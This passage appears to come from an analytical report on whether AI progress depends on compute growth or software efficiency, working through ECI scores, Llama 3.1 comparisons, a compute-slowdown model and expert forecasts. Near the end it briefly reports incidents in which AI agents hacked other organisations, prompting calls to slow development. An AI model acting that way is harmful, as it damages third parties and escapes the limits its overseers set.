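| 2.5× | 13.1 points | 17.6 points | 20.9 points |
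| None | 7.1 points | 11.6 points | 15.0 points |

The middle row uses the growth rate of AI chip sales, which may eventually limit how fast the laboratories' compute can grow. If efficiency grows threefold a year, slowing compute growth from 5× to 2.5× would reduce annual progress by about a quarter. With no growth in compute, progress would fall by 60%.

The top row should match what has happened recently, but every figure in it is well above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has observed. A gain of 14 points implies that effective compute grew by a factor of e^(14/6.5), or about 8.6 a year. Several combinations would produce that result:

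| Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Compute's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.7× | 75% |
| 2.9× | 3× | 49% |
| None | 8.6× | 0% |

All three are consistent with the present evidence, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much training compute the leading closed models of 2026 used. Even an 8.6-fold gain in efficiency is well within Epoch AI's range. The ECI record alone therefore can't show how much recent progress came from larger training runs.

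The figure of 6.5 points may also be wrong, because it comes from comparing many different models and may include some gains from better software. Comparing only Meta's Llama 3.1 models avoids this problem. Meta trained the largest, with 405 billion parameters, on the same text as the smallest, with 8 billion, so the largest took about 51 times as much compute. It scores 13.6 points higher, which is only 3.5 points for each increase in compute by a factor of e.

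The figure of 3.5 is probably too low for the leading models, because a larger network generally needs more text to make good use of its size, and Llama's largest model wasn't trained on more. But if 3.5 were right, fivefold growth in compute would account for 5.6 of the 14 points a year, or 40%. Efficiency would have to grow about elevenfold a year to account for the rest, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold.

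### If slower compute also means slower software

The calculation above assumes that software would improve just as quickly if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption, that better software comes from experiments and experiments need compute. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

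Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and E is experimental compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E has been growing steadily for some time, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If E stops growing, the growth rate of A gradually falls towards zero.

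Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow together. From this and the steady trends of 2019 to 2025, they derive that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute's growth rate halved, the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

Suppose compute growth slows from 5× to 2.5× a year, which is 57% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale (ln 2.5 / ln 5). In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would also slow to 57% of its earlier pace. In the first table, which assumes that efficiency triples every year, it would slow only to 74%. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would continue at about 40% of its earlier pace under the table's assumptions, but would eventually fade out in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

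To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too little text for their size. They don't regard this as decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top. The comparison also tests only how training compute affects capability, not whether software research would slow down with fewer experiments.

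Their forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. A one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

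These dates already look late. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is a little under four doublings away. Models would reach it in spring 2028 at the old rate of seven months per doubling. At four months per doubling, they would reach it in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

Recent history also fits the theory badly. Until 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research spending rose by 60% in 2025. Together with a 49% improvement in chip performance per dollar, this suggests that research compute grew only about 2.4-fold. Under the theory, time horizons should have grown more slowly than before, but they grew faster.

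One year of rough spending estimates can't refute the theory. Reinforcement learning may have given a temporary boost, or OpenAI may have got more research compute for its money than chip prices suggest. But the mismatch is a reason to doubt that compute growth and progress always move together, and AI assistance could be another. The model's main version leaves out both human and AI research labour, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model would stop working if they did.

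### Forecasts for the next few years

METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Even if METR is right, compute could still become a limit later, since most of the delay in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast comes after 2028.

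Forecasters have come to expect much faster AI progress. In an August 2025 METR study, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

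METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new predicted dates. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the group and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and wants laboratories to pause. But thezvi thinks some people are overreacting, and he warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the predicted dates a lot. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to include such differences.

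Noahpinion summarises two opposing arguments about future progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each gain requires more research spending than the last and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, a slowdown in spending would reduce progress sooner than the recent trend suggests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably to doing advanced research in about three years. He expects persistence and many easy discoveries to produce a similar jump in AI research. The comparison is weaker for ideas that take a large training run to check.

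### Slowing down by choice

Some limits on progress are unrelated to compute. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. Clark reports that about 1,337 people, including senior staff from the major Western laboratories, have asked the United States government to help them control the pace.

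When a laboratory delays a training run or keeps a model private for safety reasons, its public progress slows even if it has plenty of chips. In the ECI record, this slowdown looks the same as one caused by a shortage of compute. The record could also miss a speedup, because public scores leave out models that laboratories have trained but not released.
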